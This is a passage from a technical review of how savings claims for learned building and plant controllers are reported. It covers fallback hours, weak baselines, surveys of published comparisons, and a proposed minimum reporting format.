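MPC had fewer safety violations than RL even though its planner compared only 16 candidate plans at a time. It took about 55 times as much computing time to run, although RL first needed 78 minutes of training. The longer running time is an argument for RL if the platform's computers can't keep up with MPC, but the comparison doesn't show that they can't.

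### What the four studies disclose

The table lists what each study gives on the four matters that can invalidate a claimed saving.

| Study | Source of the main figures | Violations | Worst cases | Learning cost | Tuning of the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darmstadt heating | Site, three days per controller | Temperature shortfall for both controllers | No separate figure | Trained in simulation; modelling effort described, without hours | Existing rules; no tuning budget |
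| Office heating | RL on site; comparison in a digital twin | Total for each controller | One failure described in detail | Online learning included in the two weeks | One improved rule set; PI at a single setpoint |
| Compressed air | Simulation of one recorded day | Upper pressure limit only | One representative day | Trained in simulation | Proprietary controller |
| Offshore gas | Simplified digital twin | Number and total size for each controller | Temperature charts for one disturbance | 78 minutes of training | PI with fixed setpoints |

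The study furthest from a real plant has some of the clearest violation figures. Violations are easy to count in a simulator, where every temperature is known exactly, so detailed safety figures don't necessarily mean that a controller has controlled a real plant.

None of the studies gives a full tuning budget. Silvestri and colleagues come closest, attributing 30% of the expert effort to setting up and tuning the RL controller and 40% to validation, monitoring and refinement. They don't give the total hours, so an owner can't turn these shares into a cost.

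### Two famous industrial claims

The best-known claim for learned control concerns Google's data centres. Bezold and colleagues cite it as a large-scale deployment with "up to 40% efficiency gains". DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced the figure in 2016 as a cut in the energy used for cooling. If cooling uses 10% of a data centre's electricity, a 40% cut in cooling energy lowers the total by only 4%. "Up to" also means that 40% is the top of a range, and the average isn't given. This one-line claim gives no information about violations, worst cases, learning cost or how the incumbent was tuned.

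The automation company Yokogawa announced in 2022 that an RL controller had run a distillation process at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. The run is good evidence that the controller can operate for weeks on real equipment. It isn't evidence of a saving, which would require a comparison with the previous way of running the process. It also puts only a loose limit on rare failures. Even if there were no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be about 8% of days, or 30 days a year.

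Without the underlying data, a reader does best to treat these headlines as case reports. A buyer could ask either company for a daily log showing which controller was in charge, how much energy the plant used and every limit it broke.

### Who gets the credit when the fallback runs

Such a log matters because many industrial installations have two controllers, a learned one and a fallback. If the fallback runs 5% of the hours, the season's energy use and violations result from both controllers. Those hours are also unlikely to be a random sample, since a fallback takes over when something is going wrong.

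A hypothetical chiller plant runs for 2,000 hours in a season. The learned controller handles 1,900 ordinary hours, and the fallback, the old rule set, handles the 100 hottest. The last column shows what the rules would have done if they had run the whole season alone.

| | Learned controller's hours | Fallback's hours | Combined system | Incumbent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
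| Energy (kWh) | 684,000 | 88,000 | 772,000 | 840,000 |
| Hours in violation | 6 | 24 | 30 | 10 |
| Share of hours in violation | 0.3% | 24% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The incumbent alone would have used 400 kWh in each ordinary hour and 800 kWh in each hot one. The fallback uses 880 kWh in each hot hour because the plant is already too warm when it takes over.

These figures can produce three different savings. The combined system saves 8.1%, which is how much the owner's electricity bill falls. In the 1,900 ordinary hours, the learned controller saves 10%, because it uses 360 kWh an hour instead of 400. Comparing its 360 kWh with the incumbent's whole-season average of 420 kWh gives 14%, which is wrong because only the incumbent's average includes the hot hours.

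The violations are even easier to misread. The combined system was in violation for three times as many hours as the incumbent would have been. Only six of those hours occurred while the learned controller was in charge, a rate of 0.3%, which looks better than the incumbent's 0.5%. The fallback looks dangerous, with a rate of 24%, but it may have spent most of its hours in violation correcting a situation that the learned controller had created.

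One could instead assign each violation to the controller that was in charge when it began. This would count a violation against a learned controller that breaks a limit and then hands over, but not against one that switches off too many chillers and hands over just before the water gets too warm. The combined result avoids this problem because it does not require deciding which controller caused each violation.

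In a field trial that alternates controllers, every hour of a day assigned to the learned controller should count towards its result, including the hours when the fallback ran. In the two chiller-plant trials, that would include the periods when control returned automatically to the old rules. Medical trials have a similar rule, called intention to treat, which counts patients in the group they were assigned to even if they stop taking the drug.

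The combined result isn't enough on its own because it doesn't show how much of the time the learned controller runs. A combined saving of 4% could come from a learned controller that saves 4% and runs all the time, or from one that saves 10% but runs only 40% of the time, with the fallback matching the incumbent for the rest. In the second case, the owner still depends on the old rules for most hours and has to maintain them. The intervention rate and the results without the fallback's hours together distinguish the two cases. They also help engineers decide whether to improve the learned controller or prevent the conditions that make it hand over to the fallback.

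Lademann and colleagues include any fallback periods in the Darmstadt results, which is the right choice for the main figures. The temperature shortfall of 3.5°C is therefore the result for RL and its fallback together. The summary doesn't include the number of interventions, so RL might have done worse alone, or the fallback might never have acted.

An intervention rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what triggers an intervention. During production in Darmstadt, the target at the top of the buffer is 70°C, but the fallback doesn't respond to cold water until the middle of the buffer falls below 45°C. The network could therefore run well below its target for days without an intervention. A stricter trigger would produce more interventions and probably fewer cold hours, so a higher rate can go with better service. In the Dübendorf office, the fallback responded only to technical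 faults, so the rate could have been zero even though the office was cold.

If interventions take up 5% of a 2,000-hour season, there may have been 100 lasting one hour each, which might mean that the controller regularly comes too close to a limit. There may also have been only one, caused by a broken connection that lasted about four days. A useful report gives the number of interventions, their total and longest duration, and the reason for each, such as a temperature limit, a lost connection or an operator's decision to take over.

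## Surveys of published comparisons and standards for reporting them

Each of the four industrial studies left out something an owner would need, but four studies are too few to show how common such gaps are. Surveys measure this by checking every paper in a field against the same questions. The clearest survey of weak baselines comes from the neighbouring field of programs that solve the equations of fluid flow.

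### Seventy-six wins over standard solvers

Engineers describe moving air, water and heat with partial differential equations. Standard solvers approximate the answer on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce an answer faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed, or some proxy for speed, with a standard solver's. They left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular method, because researchers already knew that these were slower than standard solvers.

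They found 82 articles. In 76 of them (93%) the learned solver beat the standard one, in four it lost, and in two the result was similar or mixed. McGreivy and Hakim then checked the main result of each of the 76 against two rules:

- Compare the two solvers at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
- Compare against an efficient standard method for that equation.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 followed both. More articles broke the first rule (at least 41) than the second (25). A typical article compared a fast, less accurate network with the slow, highly accurate solver that had produced the network's training data. The standard solver would also have been faster on a coarser grid. Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

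The verdicts are the two reviewers' own judgements, although they counted an article as passing when they were unsure. They also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original in nine of them, and it beat the learned solver in seven. The other three show that a method can still be good even if its paper used a weak baseline. The reviewers mostly picked highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field.

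These percentages are about solvers and should not be quoted for controllers, but the two rules carry over. Just as a solver can trade accuracy for speed, a controller can save energy by allowing more violations, so the first rule becomes a comparison at equal violations or equal energy use. Suppose the incumbent at a chiller plant uses 10,000 kWh a day and causes 1 degree-hour of discomfort, while a learned controller uses 9,300 kWh and causes 4. An engineer could raise the incumbent's water setpoint until the incumbent also causes 4 degree-hours. If its energy use then falls to 9,200 kWh, the learned controller uses about 1% more energy than the incumbent, instead of 7% less. The second rule requires a competently tuned incumbent.

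Published comparisons are harder to check for controllers than for solvers. McGreivy and Hakim could rerun a solver on their own computers, but nobody can repeat a summer trial at a chiller plant under the same conditions, so checking depends more on what the original report contains.

### Win rates in feature selection

A smaller survey covers feature selection, the task of choosing which measurements a predictive program should use. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) picked 28 well-known papers by hand. They could calculate a win rate, the share of datasets on which the new method beat every baseline, for 25 of them. The average win rate was 78%.

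| Period | Average datasets | Average baselines | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 76% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 69% |

Some of the decline in the table is arithmetic, so the table does not prove that weak testing produced the early wins. If all methods were equally good, a new one would come first on a third of datasets against two baselines and on an eighth against seven. When a paper reported several configurations, Ebiele and colleagues used the one with the highest win rate, which raises the averages. The numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods together explain 33% of the variation in win rates, but with only 25 papers, three irrelevant variables would explain about 12% by chance.

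So the counts are sound, but they are weak evidence of bias. In practice, they are useful as a warning about selection. A vendor with trials at ten sites could publish only the best three, and each published result could still be accurate.

### What studies of building control report

Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed every peer-reviewed field test of these methods in heating and cooling that they could find, a total of 206 tests in 104 papers. Field papers made up only 4% of the 2,892 papers on these methods, and most of the 104 tested MPC. An older review by Wang and Hong, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite, found that 11% of studies of RL in buildings had tested it in a real building.

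According to Khabbazi and colleagues, 71% of the field papers used a protocol that may give unreliable estimates of savings. They looked for three problems: a baseline that ran only in simulation, control of a small part of the building, and a test shorter than a week. In commercial buildings, reported energy savings averaged 27% in tests on part of a building and 13% in tests on whole buildings. In homes, reported cost savings averaged 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones. All these averages give longer tests more weight.

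Carry-over is a likely cause of the second gap, because if a new controller lets rooms cool down, the old one has to reheat the walls after the test. The differences could have other causes too, since nobody assigned protocols to buildings at random. The 53 tests that remained after the review removed the doubtful ones still showed attractive average cost savings of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

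Many papers left out even basic information. Only 9% gave a confidence interval for their savings, and only 13 of the 104 mentioned the cost or difficulty of installing and running the controller. The reviewers had to contact researchers for missing information on 45 papers. Their analysis concentrates on energy and cost, so it doesn't count how many papers reported violations for both controllers, which an owner would most want to know.

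The error from controlling part of a building has a simple formula. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, consider one controlled zone next to a zone that stays at its usual temperature. If energy prices change slowly,

$$\frac{\text{overestimate}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ measures how easily heat passes between the two zones and $\alpha_{10}$ how easily it passes between the controlled zone and the outdoors. In their simulated example, a controller lowered the temperature in a quarter of a building during five cold days. The heating bill for that quarter fell from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. But heat leaked in from next door, where the bill rose by $1.21. The true saving was $0.62, or 6% of the controlled zone's bill. For a room with no outside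 walls, the formula makes the whole saving fictitious. Of the 80 commercial papers in the larger review, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of those explicitly corrected for this.

It is harder to say how well these studies tune their PID baselines. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give no count in their narrative review, but their examples vary a good deal. In a simulated chemical reactor whose catalyst aged, an RL system that kept readjusting the PID gains beat a PID loop with constant gains. The study left for future work a comparison with gain scheduling, a standard technique that changes the gains as conditions change. A study of an air-handling unit did better by tuning the PID baseline with a genetic algorithm, an automatic search method, though only in simulation.

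The choice of baseline can also reverse the result of a comparison. In simulation, the RL cooling controller for the Dübendorf office used less energy than three rule sets, but Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that it used 29% more than an ideal MPC controller with similar temperature control. An owner can't buy an ideal controller, so the rule sets are the better baseline for deciding whether to replace an existing one, but the MPC comparison shows how much more energy could be saved.

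Benchmarks can give every study the same baseline. *Building2Building* (2026) supplies conventional controllers modelled on an industry guideline for high-performance control sequences, a stronger baseline than many papers choose. Its summary score divides the learned controller's return by the baseline's. If the return combines energy and comfort, readers can't tell from the score which of them improved. The score can also be misread, because lower is better when returns are negative. For example, a controller with a return of −90 against a baseline of −100 scores 0.9.

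### Comparisons by people with nothing to promote

Most of these comparisons are done by the people who built the new method. Boulesteix and Eugster (2018), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, argue that such comparisons are useful illustrations but poor evidence that the new method is better. Developers adjust their method while looking at the test data. They also look for a programming error when their own method does badly, but accept a bad result for a rival as plausible.

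Publication adds to the problem even if every team is honest. In one example, ten teams try the same idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. One gets a lucky result and another tunes the idea until it looks good, so the literature contains two successes and no failures.

Their remedy is the neutral comparison study. Its main purpose must be the comparison itself, its authors must be reasonably neutral towards the methods, and they must give reasons for their choice of measures, methods and test cases. Boulesteix and Eugster concede that such a study still depends on somewhat arbitrary choices and often includes too few datasets.

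A more serious objection is that neutral authors may run a method badly. Someone who has never trained a particular RL controller could easily pick a poor learning rate and then report that the controller failed.

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, studied two pairs of papers on the analysis of genetic data. The papers in each pair proposed rival methods for the same task. Nießl and colleagues reproduced each paper's results, then tested each method with the datasets, competitors and measures from the rival's paper. Three of the four methods did worse on the rival's test, mainly because the datasets were different. They conclude that bias may not be the only reason, since the teams that proposed the methods also differed in expertise and in the applications they had in mind. The experiment covered only four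 methods, and the papers were unusually open, because most of the others considered had no public code that reproduced their results.

For controllers, the solution is to have the people who know each controller tune it, within the same budget, while a neutral team sets the limits, chooses the test conditions and runs the scored trial. The incumbent also needs an expert, perhaps the engineer who maintains the plant. Yan and colleagues did part of this by asking Pensieve's developers for advice. Two vendors could also copy the genetics experiment by each installing its controller at the other's demonstration site.

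### What existing standards ask for

Medicine has the longest experience of requiring benefits and harms in the same report. Its CONSORT statement is a checklist for publishing randomised trials, and Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, revised it to cover harms throughout. Among other things, it requires researchers to:

- define the harms they will measure in advance, as they do for benefits, and say how and when they measured them
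- describe how they identified harms that they had not planned to measure
- give the result for each group, with the size of the effect and its precision, in both absolute and relative terms
- report zero events if they observed no harms
- explain why they omitted any outcome and say where readers can find the data.

Junqueira and colleagues also advise against reporting only harms above a threshold, such as those affecting at least 5% of patients. A similar threshold in a chiller trial would omit a single plant shutdown but keep frequent, minor temperature drift. They warn that grouping events can hide a serious harm among mild ones, and they ask researchers to avoid the word "safe" because it can suggest that no harm is possible. A plant owner learns more about a controller from "nine hours above 45°F in 40 days" than from "safe operation".

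Publishing a checklist doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. Of 522 trials, between 9% and 69% reported each item from the 2004 version, and reporting had improved only slightly since that version came out. A standard for controllers would probably need enforcement by journals that return incomplete papers, or by buyers who make the report a condition of payment.

Building control has something closer to the subject in BOPTEST, a set of simulated buildings for testing controllers. Its measures appear in IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, from the International Building Performance Simulation Association. Every test case calculates energy use, operating cost, emissions, peak demand, air quality and thermal discomfort as separate figures. Discomfort over a period is

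$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z=1}^{N}\int_{t_0}^{t_f} |s_z(t)|\,dt$$

where *N* is the number of zones and $s_z(t)$ is how far zone *z* is outside its comfort range. A controller can't hide discomfort behind an energy saving here, but the average over zones can hide a bad room. If one of ten zones has 50 degree-hours and the rest have none, *D* is 5, the same as if every zone had 5. The core measures cover the worst moments of energy demand and not of discomfort, and they include no record of how anyone tuned the baseline.

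BOPTEST provides more information about the time, data and money a controller requires. Developers report installation time, the amount of training data and the disturbance needed to collect it in bands, such as "between a week and a month" for installation. IBPSA also defines a maximum capital cost, which is the most an owner could pay and still recover the money in five years. For a saving of 40,000 euros a year, the maximum is 200,000 euros. The formula does not include losses during learning.

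Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports for RL systems in 2022. A Reward Report states what a system optimises and the assumptions behind that choice, and its owners update it as the deployed system changes. That suits a controller that retrains every day, but a Reward Report documents a single system rather than comparing two.

### A minimum report

None of these standards is enough on its own for a controller comparison, but together they cover most of what a report needs. The table below shows a minimum report, with entries from an imaginary trial at a chiller plant. Three controllers ran for 40 days each: the plant's existing rules, the same rules after retuning, and a learned controller. Entries with three figures list them in that order.

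| Field | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question and success rule | Replacement or method; the rule, fixed in advance | Replace this plant's rules? Energy must fall, and extra violations must stay under 0.5 hours a day |
| System boundary | Equipment and rooms whose energy counts | Chillers, towers, pumps and the building's fans |
| Controllers | Versions, retraining, inputs, fallback | Learned version 3, retrained weekly; uses a weather forecast; retuned rules as fallback |
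| Limits | Each limit, its source and any changes | Supply water at most 45°F, from the clinic's specification; no changes |
| Trial design | Site or simulation for each controller; order, dates, exclusions | All on site; random order in each three-day block; no days excluded |
| Performance | Absolute and relative, with intervals | 10,000, 9,400 and 9,100 kWh a day; learned saves 3.2% over retuned (0.4 to 6.0%) |
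| Violations | Number, total time and largest excess, including zeros | 16, 11 and 6 violations; 12, 8 and 9 hours; 1.5, 1.2 and 3.0°F |
| Worst cases | Longest violation, rare events, stress tests | 2, 1.5 and 5 hours; no shutdowns; no stress tests |
| Learning phase | Energy and violations from the first day on site | Three weeks before the trial: 6% extra energy, 14 hours in violation |
| Tuning | The tuning statement for each controller | Attached |
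| Fallback use | Number, total time, longest, reasons | 4 interventions, 11 hours, longest 5 hours; all for warm water |
| Cost | Installation and yearly upkeep | 60,000 euros; 10 person-days a year |
| Omissions and interests | Outcomes left out, abandoned trials, who ran and paid for the trial | Humidity recorded but not analysed; the vendor ran the trial |
| Data | Where readers can find the log | Hourly log for all three controllers |

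The example shows why the fields have to appear together. The learned controller saves 9% compared with the rules as found, but 3.2% compared with the retuned rules. Its extra violations average less than two minutes a day, with an upper bound of roughly 0.26 hours, so it passes the joint test for savings and safety. But one of its violations lasted five hours, while the longest under the retuned rules lasted 1.5 hours. The owner of a building with a clinic could therefore reasonably refuse a controller that the owner of an office block could reasonably accept.

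Choosing the measurement boundary takes some thought, because warmer supply water saves electricity at the chillers but may require the building's fans to blow more air to remove the same heat. If the plant saves 900 kWh a day and the fans use 400 kWh more, a report based on the plant's own meter would show nearly twice the true saving.

Tables must distinguish zero from "not measured", because an empty cell could mean either that there were no shutdowns or that nobody kept a record. The trial had no shutdowns in 40 days, which by the rule of three is still consistent with shutdowns on up to about 7% of days.

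A study that claims one method is better than another should use independent training runs, rather than days, as the unit of evidence, and report the return and safety cost of every run, including failed ones. It should also name every plant or task the researchers tried, since readers can't otherwise tell ten wins out of ten from ten out of thirty.

### Expense

Measurement can cost more than the controller. Khabbazi and colleagues describe one commercial MPC project that spent $975 on control hardware and $7,330 on instruments to verify the result. A small office that might save a few hundred euros a year can't justify that expense, let alone three months of alternating between controllers.

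The minimum report doesn't require new instruments, however. Each field needs an entry, but the entry can be "not measured". Most entries come from records that a trial produces anyway, because a controller that acts on temperatures every few minutes has to receive them. Writing the report also adds little work: another commercial project in the same review took 239 person-days, so five days spent on a report would have added about 2%.

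Vendors can also spread the cost of a full trial across sites. If the trial costs 20,000 euros and the vendor sells the same standard installation to 100 similar sites, each site's share is 200 euros. Each owner then needs only a shorter check that the results hold in their building.

### Commercial secrecy

Companies have legitimate secrets, such as a trained network, a reward function or a factory's output, but none of the fields requires the first two. A vendor can report costs and effort in bands like those in BOPTEST, for example by saying that installation takes between a week and a month, without publishing its staffing. A factory that doesn't want competitors to work out its production from its energy use could publish that use as a percentage of the incumbent's, and show the absolute figures to an independent auditor or to buyers under a confidentiality agreement.

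Violations are harder to disclose, because a record of overheated batches could embarrass a manufacturer or draw its regulator's attention. A company is free to keep that record private, but the public cannot then judge the saving, which may have come from the violations. The consistent choices are to publish both figures or neither.

### Limits that differ between sites

A clinic may need water at 45°F while an office could tolerate 47°F, so a violation at one site might be normal operation at the other. The total number of violations across such sites therefore has no clear meaning. Researchers should instead report each site's results against that site's own limits, and can then summarize them as the share of sites where each controller met those limits.

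Readers with a different limit need more than the site's own count. A short table of time spent above several temperatures lets them apply their own, as in this imaginary season:

| Supply water above | Incumbent, hours | Learned controller, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 45°F | 10 | 30 |
| 46°F | 6 | 8 |
| 47°F | 4 | 1 |
| 48°F | 2 | 0 |

The learned controller has three times as many violations as the incumbent when the limit is 45°F, but a quarter as many when the limit is 47°F. A report that counted only hours above 45°F would have needlessly discouraged the office owner. The table is still only a first guide for that owner, because a controller with its limit set to 47°F could run warmer.
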